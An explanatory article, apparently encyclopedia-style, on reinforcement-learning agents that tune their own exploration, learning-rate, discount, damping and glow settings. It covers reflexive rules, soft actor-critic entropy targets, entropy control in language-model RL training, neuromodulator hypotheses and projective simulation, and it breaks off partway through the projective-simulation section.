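# Reinforcement-learning agents that learn their own exploration, memory and decay settings

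## The settings of a learning agent and why no fixed value suits every task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot or a real machine, and after each action it receives a number that measures how well it did. Nobody shows it the right action. How it searches for one depends on a few settings that its designers choose beforehand. These control how far it moves an estimate when new evidence contradicts it, how often it tries something other than the action it currently rates best, and how much weight it gives to distant rewards.

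Designers usually find good values by running the whole learning process many times and keeping the values that scored best. Alternatively, a second layer of learning can adjust the settings while the agent runs. Researchers have worked on this approach since at least 1992, when Richard Sutton published a rule for tuning learning rates.

### How the agent learns

At each time step t the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ₊₁ and arrives in a new state sₜ₊₁. Its policy is the rule, usually a probabilistic one, that picks an action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

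rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a state is the average size of this sum when the agent starts from s and follows its policy. The agent has only an estimate of V, and it improves the estimate by checking it for consistency: on average, the value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The mismatch is the temporal-difference error,

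δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and the agent corrects its estimate by a fraction α of it, the learning rate:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ.

Suppose the agent values both the current state and the next one at 10, receives a reward of 2, and uses γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, the error is 1, and the estimate for the current state moves to 10.1.

The agent can also compare its estimate with the next two or three rewards plus the estimated value of the state that follows, or with all the rewards up to the end of the task. The trace parameter λ blends these targets, giving the n-step one a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. At λ = 0 the target is the next reward plus the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, and at λ = 1 it is the observed rewards alone.

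To choose actions, many agents keep a separate estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and turn these into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

Here β is the inverse of the temperature. With two actions worth 1 and 0, an agent with β = 1 takes the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 5 takes it 99% of the time. A cruder method, ε-greedy choice, takes the best-looking action except for a fraction ε of the time, when it picks at random. Agents built on large neural networks often output action probabilities directly. To keep the probabilities from concentrating on one action, their designers add a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness, to the training objective. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses a training loss of this kind, a weighted sum of a value term, a policy term and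 an entropy term. Raising the entropy weight has much the same effect as raising the temperature.

### What each setting controls

The settings fall into three groups. Exploration settings control how often the agent departs from the action that looks best. Memory settings control how fast new experience displaces old. Decay settings control how fast a reward's influence fades with time, either when the agent anticipates the reward or when it assigns credit for it afterwards. Two of the settings below, the damping rate and the glow decay rate, belong to projective simulation, a learning model that stores experience as a network of weighted links.

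| Group | Setting | What it controls | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Temperature (1/β) or entropy weight | Randomness of action choice | The agent settles on the first action that pays and misses better ones | It keeps taking actions it already rates as poor |
| Memory | Learning rate α | Size of each correction | Learning is slow and outdated estimates linger | Estimates swing with every chance reward |
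| Memory | Damping rate d | Speed of forgetting | Old habits survive a change in the task | Useful knowledge fades and success hits a ceiling |
| Decay | Discount factor γ | Weight of each further step of delay | The agent grabs small rewards now | Learning is slow and rests on unreliable long-range predictions |
| Decay | Trace parameter λ | Reliance on observed rewards over own estimates | Errors in one estimate leak into others, and credit travels back slowly | Targets are noisy |
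| Decay | Glow decay rate k | Speed at which past choices lose their claim on a reward | Credit reaches choices that had nothing to do with the reward | Only the last choice gets credit |

The need to tune the discount factor, γ, is the least obvious of these. *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer and Doya, 2003) gives several reasons not to set it too close to 1, even though it seems that an agent should always care about the future as much as possible. Discounting by γ is equivalent to facing a constant risk of 1 − γ of dying at each step, and real agents have limited lives. An animal must eat before it starves. Long-range predictions are worthless in a world that is very random or keeps changing. The difficulty of learning values also grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead (10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99).

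Real training runs do not always follow the table. *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026) varied the settings of one agent trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm. A higher learning rate for the policy sped up early improvement but then made training unstable, as expected. A discount factor of 0.9 earned the highest average reward but also made training unstable. Lower discount factors sped up learning but produced signs of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills the agent had already learned. Changing one setting can therefore cause problems that seem to come from another.

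### A running estimate when the world jumps

The simplest possible learner shows why the right value depends on the task. It has one action and keeps a running estimate Q of the average reward R:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q).

If the true average jumps after the estimate has settled, each update removes a fraction α of the remaining gap, so (1 − α)ⁿ of the gap is left after n updates. Closing 95% of the gap takes about 28 updates with α = 0.1 and about 298 with α = 0.01. The larger α also makes the estimate noisier, because random variation in each reward moves it more. The variance of a settled estimate is α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single reward, or about 5.3% of it at α = 0.1 and 0.5% at α = 0.01.

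The better learner depends on how often the true average jumps. Suppose the average alternates between two levels one standard deviation of the noise apart. If it switches every 100 steps, the fast learner has a mean squared error of about 0.11 times the noise variance and the slow learner about 0.24, because the slow learner closes only 63% of the gap before the next switch. If it switches every 10,000 steps, the slow learner is better, with an error of 0.010 times the noise variance compared with 0.053 for the fast learner.

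A short calculation gives the best value. For jumps of size D that come N steps apart, with noise of standard deviation σ, the lag after each jump costs about D²/(2αN) per step and the noise costs about ασ²/2. The sum is smallest at

α ≈ D/(σ√N),

provided the estimate has time to settle between jumps. A world that changes a hundred times less often calls for a learning rate ten times smaller. An agent that does not know N cannot work this out in advance. Its own errors do carry a clue, however, because a lagging estimate makes a long run of errors with the same sign.

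Published settings also vary from task to task. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses entropy temperatures for the soft actor-critic algorithm that range from 0.01 for a simulated swimmer to 0.2 for a hopping robot, while the discount factor stays at 0.99 on all six tasks. A list of settings does not show how much worse other values would have performed.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 114 sets of recorded behaviour. They compared how much scores varied across settings with how much they varied across random seeds, which are repeated runs that differ only by chance. Scores varied more across settings in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs. Most algorithms responded mainly to one to three settings, but these often differed between datasets.

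The same study also suggests that perfect tuning may add little. Among the best quarter of configurations, the choice of settings mattered about as little as the random seed. The team also derived default settings that worked well on other datasets, so a sensible default often ranks near the top. But these agents learned from fixed recordings, so the study did not test exploration, and the task stayed the same while they learned.

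### Why a preset schedule is not enough

Designers have long known that one constant value is a compromise, so they usually vary the settings on a schedule. In the typical schedule that Schweighofer and Doya describe, the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to time and β rises steadily, so the agent explores widely at first and less as it learns. They add that such schedules cannot handle a changing environment.

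The best α for the running estimate depends on whether the environment changes. If α is 1/n at the n-th step, the estimate is the average of all rewards so far, which is ideal in a stable environment. But if the environment changes after 1,000 steps, the estimate needs another 19,000 steps to close 95% of the gap between the old average reward and the new one.

The harm from fading exploration is harder to see. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) used a typical schedule for its gridworld tasks, in which ε starts at 1 and is repeatedly multiplied by 0.9985 until it reaches a floor of 0.05, after just under 2,000 reductions. The learning rate was 0.01. Suppose an agent with these settings has reached the floor in a task with one state and four actions, where its preferred action gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. If the reward for the preferred action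 drops to −1, the agent abandons it after about 70 steps, because it takes that action nearly every time. If one of the other actions starts to give a reward of 2 instead, the agent tries it only once in 80 steps. The estimate for that action needs 69 tries to overtake the preferred one, so the switch takes about 5,500 steps, compared with fewer than 300 at the original ε of 1. The schedule lowers ε as time passes, regardless of when the rewards change.

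### What the no-free-lunch theorems do and do not imply

Work on self-adjusting agents often makes a more general argument based on the no-free-lunch theorems. *Meta-learning within Projective Simulation* (Makmal, Melnikov and colleagues, 2018), for example, cites them as proof that no fixed set of parameters can be optimal in every environment. That conclusion is right, but the theorems support self-tuning less than this argument suggests.

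*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the basic result with an example in which someone predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of outcomes. Any prediction method makes no errors in one sequence, one error in three sequences, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Averaged over all eight, every method does as well as a coin toss.

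A statistician who starts by treating all functions from inputs to k possible outputs as equally likely also learns nothing about unseen inputs from the seen ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that the data rule out the functions that disagree with them, but every output at an unseen input still has probability 1/k.

The trouble for self-tuning is that the argument applies one level up as well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who choose among the same learning algorithms. One picks whichever did best on held-out data, the other whichever did worst. Since a rule for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm, the theorems cover both scientists, and over all possible problems the perverse one wins as often as the sensible one, once each win is weighted by its size. An agent together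 with its tuning layer is likewise just a bigger algorithm. Averaged over every conceivable world, it gains nothing on an agent with frozen settings. (Strictly, these theorems concern prediction and search, and applying them to an agent that acts is an extension.)

Tuning can still help in practice despite these theorems. Wolpert uses the even spread over all problems as a mathematical tool and does not claim that it describes the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming such a spread amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They still accept that no learner which works from data alone is universal, so each one has a built-in bias. Wolpert warns, though, that the real world's lack of uniformity does not by itself justify any particular algorithm. Justifying one also requires stating which regularity it exploits.

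A self-tuning agent assumes a setting that has worked recently will keep working for a while. This is plausible when conditions last longer than it takes to judge a setting, or when changes keep coming at a similar rate, as in the flipping example. If conditions changed faster than the agent could gather evidence, the tuning layer would be fitting noise.

### Two levels of learning

A self-tuning agent runs two nested loops. The inner loop, called the base level, is the ordinary learner with parameters θ. It acts and updates its policy or value estimates under the current meta-parameters η. The outer loop is the meta-level. After one base-level update or after thousands, it measures how well the base level is doing, changes η, and lets the base level continue without a reset.

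The outer objective, which measures performance, has to stay fixed. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and the meta-level scores the discount factor γ by the discounted sum that γ defines. That sum is 1/(1 − γ), so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score from 10 to 100 even though the agent's behaviour has not changed. The outer objective therefore has separate settings, such as its own discount factor γ′, which the meta-level is not allowed to change.

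The same quantity can be a hyperparameter in one system and a meta-parameter in another. Zahavy and colleagues distinguish the two by how many lifetimes are used to set them. Designers choose hyperparameters by comparing many lifetimes, for instance through random search, whereas the agent tunes its meta-parameters within a single one. Their agent does this with meta-gradients, which are derivatives taken through the base level's own update. A search over 50 lifetimes takes 50 training runs and produces a value or schedule that then stays fixed. Tuning within one lifetime can respond to what happens during it, and it is the only option for an agent that nobody can restart.

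Most systems use both hyperparameters and meta-parameters. In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025), the agent learned its entropy weight during training, while its designers fixed the learning rate at 0.0007 and the discount factor at 0.99. A meta-parameter also needs a starting value, which is itself a hyperparameter.

Many authors call all of this meta-learning. Makmal and colleagues note that the term can also mean selecting a suitable learning model for a task or combining several models. In reinforcement learning, it often refers to training an agent on many tasks so that it starts a new one from a good initial state, which need not involve adjusting any setting during the agent's life.

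Makmal and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which the meta-level can work. In reflexive adaptation, it follows a fixed rule based only on recent performance. For example, it might double the learning rate when reward over the last 100 steps has dropped, and otherwise shrink it by 1%. Such a rule needs no extra memory, and it responds to the twentieth change in the environment exactly as it did to the first. In adaptation through learning, the meta-level uses the agent's whole experience. It might keep a score for each of ten possible values of a setting and favour those that have done well. This takes memory and time, because each value must be tried for long enough to tell whether its results are due to luck.

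Makmal and colleagues prefer reflexive adjustment wherever it is good enough, because it is simpler, and use learning when the best value of a setting has no straightforward relation to performance. For example, a sudden drop in reward is a fair sign that the agent should forget faster, but it doesn't indicate how many steps back the credit for a reward should reach.

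## Correcting a setting by a fixed rule

A reflexive rule needs a signal that shows which way to move a setting, and a drop in reward does not always provide one. For instance, reward can drop because the agent looks too far ahead or because it does not look far enough. Schweighofer and Doya's 2003 paper proposes varying each setting slightly at random and moving it towards the variations that were followed by better rewards.

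### Random perturbations and two averages of reward

The rule adjusts the learning rate α, the inverse temperature β and the discount factor γ at the same time. Each setting has a base value x, but the agent runs with x + ξ, where ξ is a small random number. It keeps the same ξ for many steps so that any effect on its behaviour has time to show up in the rewards.

Meanwhile the agent keeps two running averages. The shorter-run average r̄ follows the reward r, and the longer-run average r̿ follows r̄:

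r̄ ← r̄ + (r − r̄)/τ₁

r̿ ← r̿ + (r̄ − r̿)/τ₂

The time constants τ₁ and τ₂ fix how slowly each average moves. When r̄ is above r̿, the agent has recently done better than usual. The base value then changes by

x ← x + μ(r̄ − r̿)ξ,

where μ is a small step size. Suppose ξ is +0.2 and the recent reward is 0.5 above the longer-run average. The base value rises by 0.1μ. If ξ is −0.2 and the reward is 0.5 below the average, both factors are negative and the base value again rises by 0.1μ. In both cases the evidence favours a higher setting. If ξ has no effect on reward, the rises and falls cancel out over time.

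More generally, if a perturbation ξ shifts the reward difference by mξ, the average change in x is μm times the variance of ξ. The setting therefore moves up the slope m on average, without anyone calculating a derivative. Three settings can share one reward signal because each has its own random ξ. The effects of the other two average out, although they make the signal noisier.

Some settings must stay within limits, and a change of variable keeps the rule from crossing them. For example, writing γ = 1 − e⁻ˣ keeps γ between 0 and 1 for any positive x. An x of 2.3 gives γ ≈ 0.9, and an x of 4.6 gives γ ≈ 0.99.

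Schweighofer and Doya tested the rule in two simulations. One was a Markov decision task, in which the agent moves between discrete states and each choice affects both the next reward and later ones. The other was a nonlinear control task, in which the agent steers a simulated physical system. In both, the rule found suitable values and adjusted them during learning, whether or not the environment changed.

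The rule gets the clearest signal when a small change in the setting changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent with β = 1 can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 6. Waiting has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.84. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the chance of waiting from 41% to 75%, so the perturbations have a clear effect on reward. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance only from 27.0% to 27.6%, a difference that ordinary variation in reward would easily hide. The rule also adds new constants that someone has to choose (τ₁, τ₂, μ, and the size and duration of ξ).

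### Brain chemicals as settings

Schweighofer and Doya also suggested how a brain could implement the rule. Dopamine cells fire in short bursts on top of a steady background rate, and the two kinds of firing could carry the shorter-run and longer-run averages of reward.

This built on an earlier hypothesis about neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of cells deep in the brain release over wide areas. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, started from the observation that most learning robots worked only in laboratories, because experts had to tune their settings by trial and error. Even the most primitive animals adjust to unfamiliar environments without such help. Doya proposed that four neuromodulators do the tuning:

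| Neuromodulator | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Dopamine | Carries the temporal-difference error δ |
| Serotonin | Controls the discount factor γ |
| Noradrenaline | Controls the inverse temperature β |
| Acetylcholine | Controls the learning rate α |

*Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reviews later experimental findings. The dopamine proposal has strong support because recordings show that dopamine cells signal errors in predicted reward. The serotonin proposal also has good evidence behind it. Serotonin cells in rats fire more while the animals wait for food or water, and several laboratories have found that artificially activating such cells makes animals more willing to wait for delayed rewards.

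Other findings fit less well. The same serotonin cells also seem to help animals switch between choices. Grossman and colleagues proposed in 2021 that serotonin tracks recent prediction errors and helps adjust the learning rate, a role Doya had given to acetylcholine. Noradrenaline's effect may depend on the pattern of firing as well as the amount. Researchers have linked short bursts to exploiting the best option and steady activity to exploring others. In a rival theory, Yu and Dayan proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. The brain may well use chemicals to adjust its learning settings, but it probably doesn't use a separate chemical for each one.

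### A drug that changed how people adjust their learning rate

Drugs allow a more direct test. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, blocks the reabsorption of the catecholamines dopamine and noradrenaline. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, Cook, Swart and colleagues tested 102 healthy volunteers twice, once after 20 mg of the drug and once after a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which one had been given.

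In each session the volunteers made 120 choices between a blue and a green box, one of which was more likely to pay. The odds stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and reversed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile ones. The volunteers also received advice of varying reliability, shown as a frame around one of the boxes. The team worked out which learning rates best explained each person's choices. The table gives the average rates for learning from the boxes themselves, and the rates of a simulated ideal learner.

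| | Stable phases | Volatile phases |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.299 | 0.353 |
| Ideal learner | 0.16 | 0.21 |

On the placebo, people learned at the same speed in stable and volatile phases. On the drug, they learned faster in volatile phases, by about the same margin as the ideal learner, though both rates were still too high. This margin differed significantly between drug and placebo (p = 0.015), but neither the fall in the stable rate nor the rise in the volatile rate was significant on its own.

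The drug did not make people better at the task. They chose the better box 69% of the time in both sessions, and the randomness of their choices did not change significantly. Accuracy depended much more on how people weighed the advice against their own experience than on their learning rates. The drug had no significant effect on that weighting or on how fast people learned whether to trust the advice.

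The experiment supports the general idea that catecholamines help match the learning rate to the environment, but it fits the original four-part scheme poorly. In that scheme, noradrenaline controls β and acetylcholine controls α, so a drug that acts on noradrenaline and dopamine should have changed β and left α alone. The drug instead changed α but not β.

The later idea about two dopamine signals does better. Cook and colleagues speculate that the drug lets dopamine from short bursts spill over into the background level. This would bring the two signals closer together when rewards are plentiful, as they may be in stable phases, and so lower the learning rate. But the gap between the signals sets the learning rate directly in this account, whereas in Schweighofer and Doya's rule it shows whether a random perturbation helped. The experiment did not look for such perturbations.

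The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the two chemicals. Cook and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Marshall and colleagues that used a different drug for each neuromodulator. It linked noradrenaline to learning about changes in volatility, and acetylcholine to learning within a context. They also describe a model by Farashahi and colleagues in which the connections between brain cells adapt their own learning speed, with no separate system to optimise it.

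More recent work suggests that such drugs affect some people differently from others. Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2024), in *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, found that methamphetamine, another stimulant, changed how people adjusted their learning rates, and that the effect depended on how well they did the task without the drug.

### Rules for exploration alone

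Random perturbations are unnecessary when designers already know which way a setting should move. If reward suddenly falls, an agent should usually explore more. Khamassi and Tzafestas (2016), in *Active exploration in parameterized reinforcement learning*, therefore kept the two reward averages, dropped the perturbations, and set exploration directly from the difference:

β = F(μ(r̄ − r̿)) and σ = G(μ(r̄ − r̿)).

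Their simulated robot had to choose both an action and how to perform it, such as which way to turn and by what angle. The inverse temperature β governed the choice of action, and σ was the spread of the random variation in how the robot performed it. F is a straight line that keeps β positive, and G is an S-shaped curve that keeps σ between 0 and 20. When recent reward fell below the longer-run average, β went down and σ went up, so the robot explored more in both respects.

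The robot had to hold the attention of a simulated person, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. It had six actions, each with an adjustable value between −100 and 100, and only one combination of action and value worked well. Every 1,000 steps, the right combination switched between the second action at −50 and the sixth at +50. Khamassi and Tzafestas ran ten simulations of each method. With a fixed σ of 19, chosen by optimisation, the robot adapted to each switch, but attention never rose above about 6. A rival method based on uncertainty adapted faster at first, but its peak performance declined over time. With the two reward averages, the robot adapted more slowly at the start, but then explored only briefly after each switch and reached the maximum of 10.

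This is good evidence for the rule in a task where changes are sudden and lower the reward. But the rule responds to changes in reward, not to its level. If τ₁ is 10, τ₂ is 100, and reward drops from 10 to 5 and stays there, the difference between the averages reaches about −3.9 after 25 steps, which triggers strong exploration. After 300 steps the difference has shrunk to −0.3, and exploration is almost back to normal even if the agent has found nothing better. The rule also doesn't react when an option the agent has stopped trying becomes more rewarding, because the reward the agent receives stays the same.

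Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto (2002), in *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning*, used two other signals: how much the available actions differ in value, and whether the world has just behaved unexpectedly. Their inverse temperature is a product of three terms:

β(s) = β₀ · β_g · β_l(s).

Here β₀ is a constant. The local term β_l(s) is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the action values in state s, with each value weighted by how often the agent takes that action. If every reward were multiplied by 100, the action values and their standard deviation would also grow a hundredfold, and the agent would choose as before. With a fixed β, the agent would explore far less after the same change.

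The global term β_g handles changes in the environment. Their agent keeps a model of what each action leads to, and its confidence in old observations fades with time. When the result of an action contradicts the model, β_g drops to a small value b. Otherwise it climbs back towards 1:

β_g ← c + (1 − c)β_g.

The agent also receives a bonus for trying actions whose results it is unsure of.

Ishii and colleagues tested the method in a maze of 16 by 16 squares with invisible barriers. For the first 400 attempts, the shortest route took 32 moves. They then opened a gap that shortened it to 26, and after 400 more attempts they added barriers that left only a few of the 26-move routes open. The agent using the method found the shortest route every time. An agent with β fixed at 100 failed to find it after the last change and kept taking a longer one. With β fixed at 1, the agent took many more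 moves than necessary throughout. A second maze gave a similar result. The comparison would be more convincing if it included a fixed value between 1 and 100.

The method itself also needed tuning. Ishii and colleagues used five main constants: β₀, b, c, the rate of forgetting and the size of the bonus. Only β₀ was the same in both mazes. In the first maze c was 0.0005, so β_g took about 6,000 moves without a surprise to recover 95% of the way to 1. That is 200 attempts at about 30 moves each, or half the time between changes. If the maze had changed ten times as often, the agent would have had to explore almost constantly.

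### Holding randomness at a target

The most widely used rule of this kind is part of soft actor-critic, an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. The agent maximises reward plus T times the entropy of its policy, where T = 1/β is the temperature. A good value for T depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and changes as the agent improves. In 2018 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, who had developed the algorithm, added the rule to adjust T automatically.

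They changed the problem to one with a constraint: collect as much reward as possible while keeping the policy's average entropy H at or above a target H̄. The temperature then acts as a price that rises whenever there is too little entropy. The agent adjusts T to reduce the loss

J(T) = E[−T log π(a | s) − T H̄] = T(H − H̄),

where π(a | s) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of action a in state s. The slope of this loss with respect to T is H − H̄, so each update is

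T ← T − μ(H − H̄).

T falls when the policy is more random than the target, so reward counts for more, and rises when the policy is less random. Programmers usually apply the update to the logarithm of T, which keeps T positive. With a typical step size of 0.0003 and an entropy one unit above the target, T then halves in about 2,300 updates.

The standard target entropy is −1 per action dimension, so −6 for a robot with six motors. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. If each motor command lies between −1 and 1, an entropy of −1 corresponds to choosing evenly within a band covering about 18% of that range.

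This rule corrects the setting toward a target that somebody still has to choose. Unlike Khamassi and Tzafestas's rule, it does not use the reward averages, so a sudden fall in reward does not raise the target.

### What the target decides

An entropy target is easier to choose than a temperature because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards. If an agent has two actions whose values differ by g, it needs a temperature of g/ln 9 to take the worse one 10% of the time. That is 0.46 if g is 1 and 46 if g is 100. The entropy is 0.33 in both cases, so the same target works for both tasks. This may partly explain why the fixed temperatures for soft actor-critic in the previous section ranged from 0.01 to 0.2.

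But the right target still depends on how often the environment changes. An agent that takes the worse action a fraction p of the time loses pg per step. Suppose that every N steps the neglected action becomes the better one by the same margin g, and that the agent must try it k times to notice. Noticing takes k/p steps and costs g at each of them, which averages kg/(pN) per step. The total loss is smallest at

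p = √(k/N).

With k = 10, the agent should take the worse action 10% of the time if changes come every 1,000 steps, and 1% of the time if they come every 100,000 steps. The matching entropy targets are 0.33 and 0.06. Soft actor-critic's rule will keep entropy at either target, but it can't determine which target is right.

A target for average randomness also doesn't specify how random the agent should be in each state. The agent can meet it by acting a little randomly in every state, or by acting very randomly in some and predictably in the rest. Ishii and colleagues' local term varies from state to state, so their agent explored more beside the barriers, where a new gap might appear.

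### Entropy control in language-model training

Developers of large language models now face the same choice. After a model has learned to predict text, they often train it further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how the standard framework applies. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward usually comes only at the end. Developers commonly set the discount factor to 1, because every answer has a finite length. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices.

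Exploration therefore depends heavily on the entropy of those choices. Many developers use an algorithm that generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all alike, they earn the same score and the model learns nothing from them. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, without countermeasures, test performance R and entropy H follow the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b. Performance rises as entropy falls, and stops at b − a when entropy reaches zero.

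The best size for a fixed entropy bonus varies between models and tasks. In 2025 the company Skywork trained its Open Reasoner 1 models with a bonus coefficient that adjusts itself. At each training step, the coefficient rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below a target and falls by the same amount if entropy is above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target, so the target acts only as a floor. Skywork's rule responds no faster to a large shortfall than to a small one, whereas soft actor-critic's rule takes into account the size of the gap between entropy and its target.

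*EntroPIC* (2025) borrows a method from industrial control in which the correction depends on both the current gap and the accumulated past gaps. It changes how strongly the model learns from successful and unsuccessful answers, which affect entropy in different ways, rather than adjusting an entropy bonus.

These rules save developers from searching for a coefficient, but developers still have to choose a target entropy, and the right target is not obvious. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which would be nonsense at any given point, so more entropy does not always mean more useful exploration. An average entropy of 0.2 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer could come from slight randomness at every token, or from about 290 even choices between two options and complete certainty elsewhere.

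*Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) sets the target relative to the model's initial entropy and adjusts an overall coefficient to keep entropy at that target. It also varies the bonus with the difficulty of each problem. Both choices are based on experiments suggesting that entropy should stay in a moderate range below its starting level, and that problems of different difficulty call for different amounts of exploration. The method outperformed the baselines on several mathematics benchmarks. Developers using it no longer need to pick an absolute level of entropy for each model, but they still decide how far below its starting level entropy should settle.

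## A second learning network for each setting: projective simulation

When designers cannot write a fixed rule for a setting, the agent can try different values and remember which ones worked. Makmal and colleagues described such an agent in *IEEE Access* in 2016. It uses the same learning model, projective simulation, to learn its task and to choose its settings.

### A random walk through memory

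Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011) introduced the model in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*. The two physicists wanted an agent that deliberates through a simple random process that a quantum system could also carry out. The agent's memory is a network of clips. A clip is a remembered percept (something the agent has sensed), a remembered action, or a short sequence of these. Each link from one clip to another has a weight h that starts at 1.

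When the agent senses something, the matching clip becomes active. The activity then hops at random from clip to clip until it reaches an action, which the agent carries out. The probability of a hop from clip i to clip j is that link's share of all the weight leaving i:

p(j | i) = h(i, j) / Σₘ h(i, m).

A long walk lets the agent replay and recombine pieces of its past before it acts, which is how the model got its name. In the simplest version, which Makmal's team used, every percept links directly to every action, so the walk is a single hop.

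Briegel and De las Cuevas illustrated the model with an invasion game. An attacker stands at a door, shows a symbol such as a left or right arrow, and then moves one door to the left or right. The agent is the defender and gets a reward of 1 if it moves to the same door. At first it doesn't know what the symbols mean, so it blocks half the attacks. After one success with the left arrow, the link it used has a weight of 2 and the chance of repeating the move is 2/3. After ten successes, the weight is 11 and the chance is 11/12.

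### What forgetting costs

These figures assume that the agent forgets nothing. In general, the weight of a link that the agent has just used changes by

h ← h − d(h − 1) + r,

where r is the reward and d is the damping rate. Links that the agent did not use change in the same way, but without the reward. Damping pulls every weight back towards 1. With d = 0.02, a link that earns no new rewards loses half of its gains in 34 steps.

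Damping therefore limits how well the agent can perform. In the invasion game with d = 0.02, the weight of a correct link settles near 25. At that weight, the link loses 0.02 × 24 = 0.48 per step, which offsets the reward of 1 it receives slightly less often than every second step. The wrong link stays at 1, so the agent blocks about 25 attacks in 26, or 96%. Mautner, Makmal and colleagues (2013), in *Projective simulation for classical learning agents*, derived a formula for this limit that holds when d is small. It gives 98% for d = 0.01 and 91% for d = 0.05. More symbols lower the limit, because each link then fades for longer between rewards. With ten symbols and d = 0.02, it is about 83%.

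Designers can raise the ceiling without changing d. In one variant of the model, the agent records whether each link led to a reward the last time it was used. If the walk ends on a link that did not, the agent may start the walk again. An agent that finds the right action 80% of the time would find it 96% of the time with one restart, provided its record of which links led to rewards is still correct. But restarting also discourages actions that are rewarded only later, so Mautner's team turned it off for tasks with delayed rewards.

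Without damping (d = 0) there is no ceiling, but the weights of old links never decay. Makmal and colleagues simulated an attacker that reversed the meaning of its symbols whenever the agent reached 80% success. The time the agent needed grew exponentially with the number of reversals. For 80% success, the right link must be four times as heavy as the wrong one, so the first rule requires a weight of 4. After the reversal that link is the wrong one, and the other link must reach 16. The next reversal requires 64, and the tenth about four million. When the attacker instead reversed its symbols every 500 steps, the agent learned only one of the two rules, and its average success over both fell to that of random play.

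The best d therefore rises when the world changes and falls when it is stable, a pattern that a fixed rule can follow.

### Glow and delayed rewards

The update above rewards only the links that the agent used in the latest step. Mautner and colleagues added a second quantity, glow, so that earlier choices could share in the reward. Each link has a glow g, which jumps to 1 when the agent uses the link and then fades at every later step:

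g ← (1 − k)g.

The reward term in the weight update becomes g·r. With a glow decay rate of k = 1, only the latest choice gets credit. With k = 0.5, the choice before it gets half as much credit as the latest, and the one before that gets a quarter as much.

Mautner's team invented the n-ship game to test glow. Ships arrive one after another, and the agent either blocks each one or lets it pass. Blocking any ship except the last gives an immediate reward of 1. Blocking the last ship gives a reward of 5(n − 1), but only if the agent has let all the others pass. With four ships, an agent that blocks every ship gets 3 in total, and one that blocks only the last gets 15. Letting a ship pass never gives an immediate reward, so the agent can learn to do it only through glow.

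The highest usable k depends on the number of ships. At the first of two ships, blocking adds 1 to the weight of the chosen link. Letting that ship pass and then blocking the second adds 5(1 − k), which is more than 1 only if k is below 0.8. The same comparison gives a limit of about 0.63 for three ships and 0.51 for four, if one ignores glow left over from earlier games. But if k is too low, choices from previous games still glow when a reward arrives, and the agent strengthens links that had nothing to do with it. In the two-ship game, k = 0.5 worked better than both 1 and 0.25. In simulations with two, three and four ships, the best k fell with each added ship, and the range of good values became narrower.

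The best value of k falls when a third ship joins the game and rises when that ship disappears, so the agent has to learn k.

### A small network for each setting

Makmal's team gave the agent two extra networks, one to set k and one to set d. Each has one percept clip and several action clips, and choosing an action changes the setting. The glow network has ten actions, which set k to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It works like the main network, with random hops, weights that start at 1, and its own damping rate.

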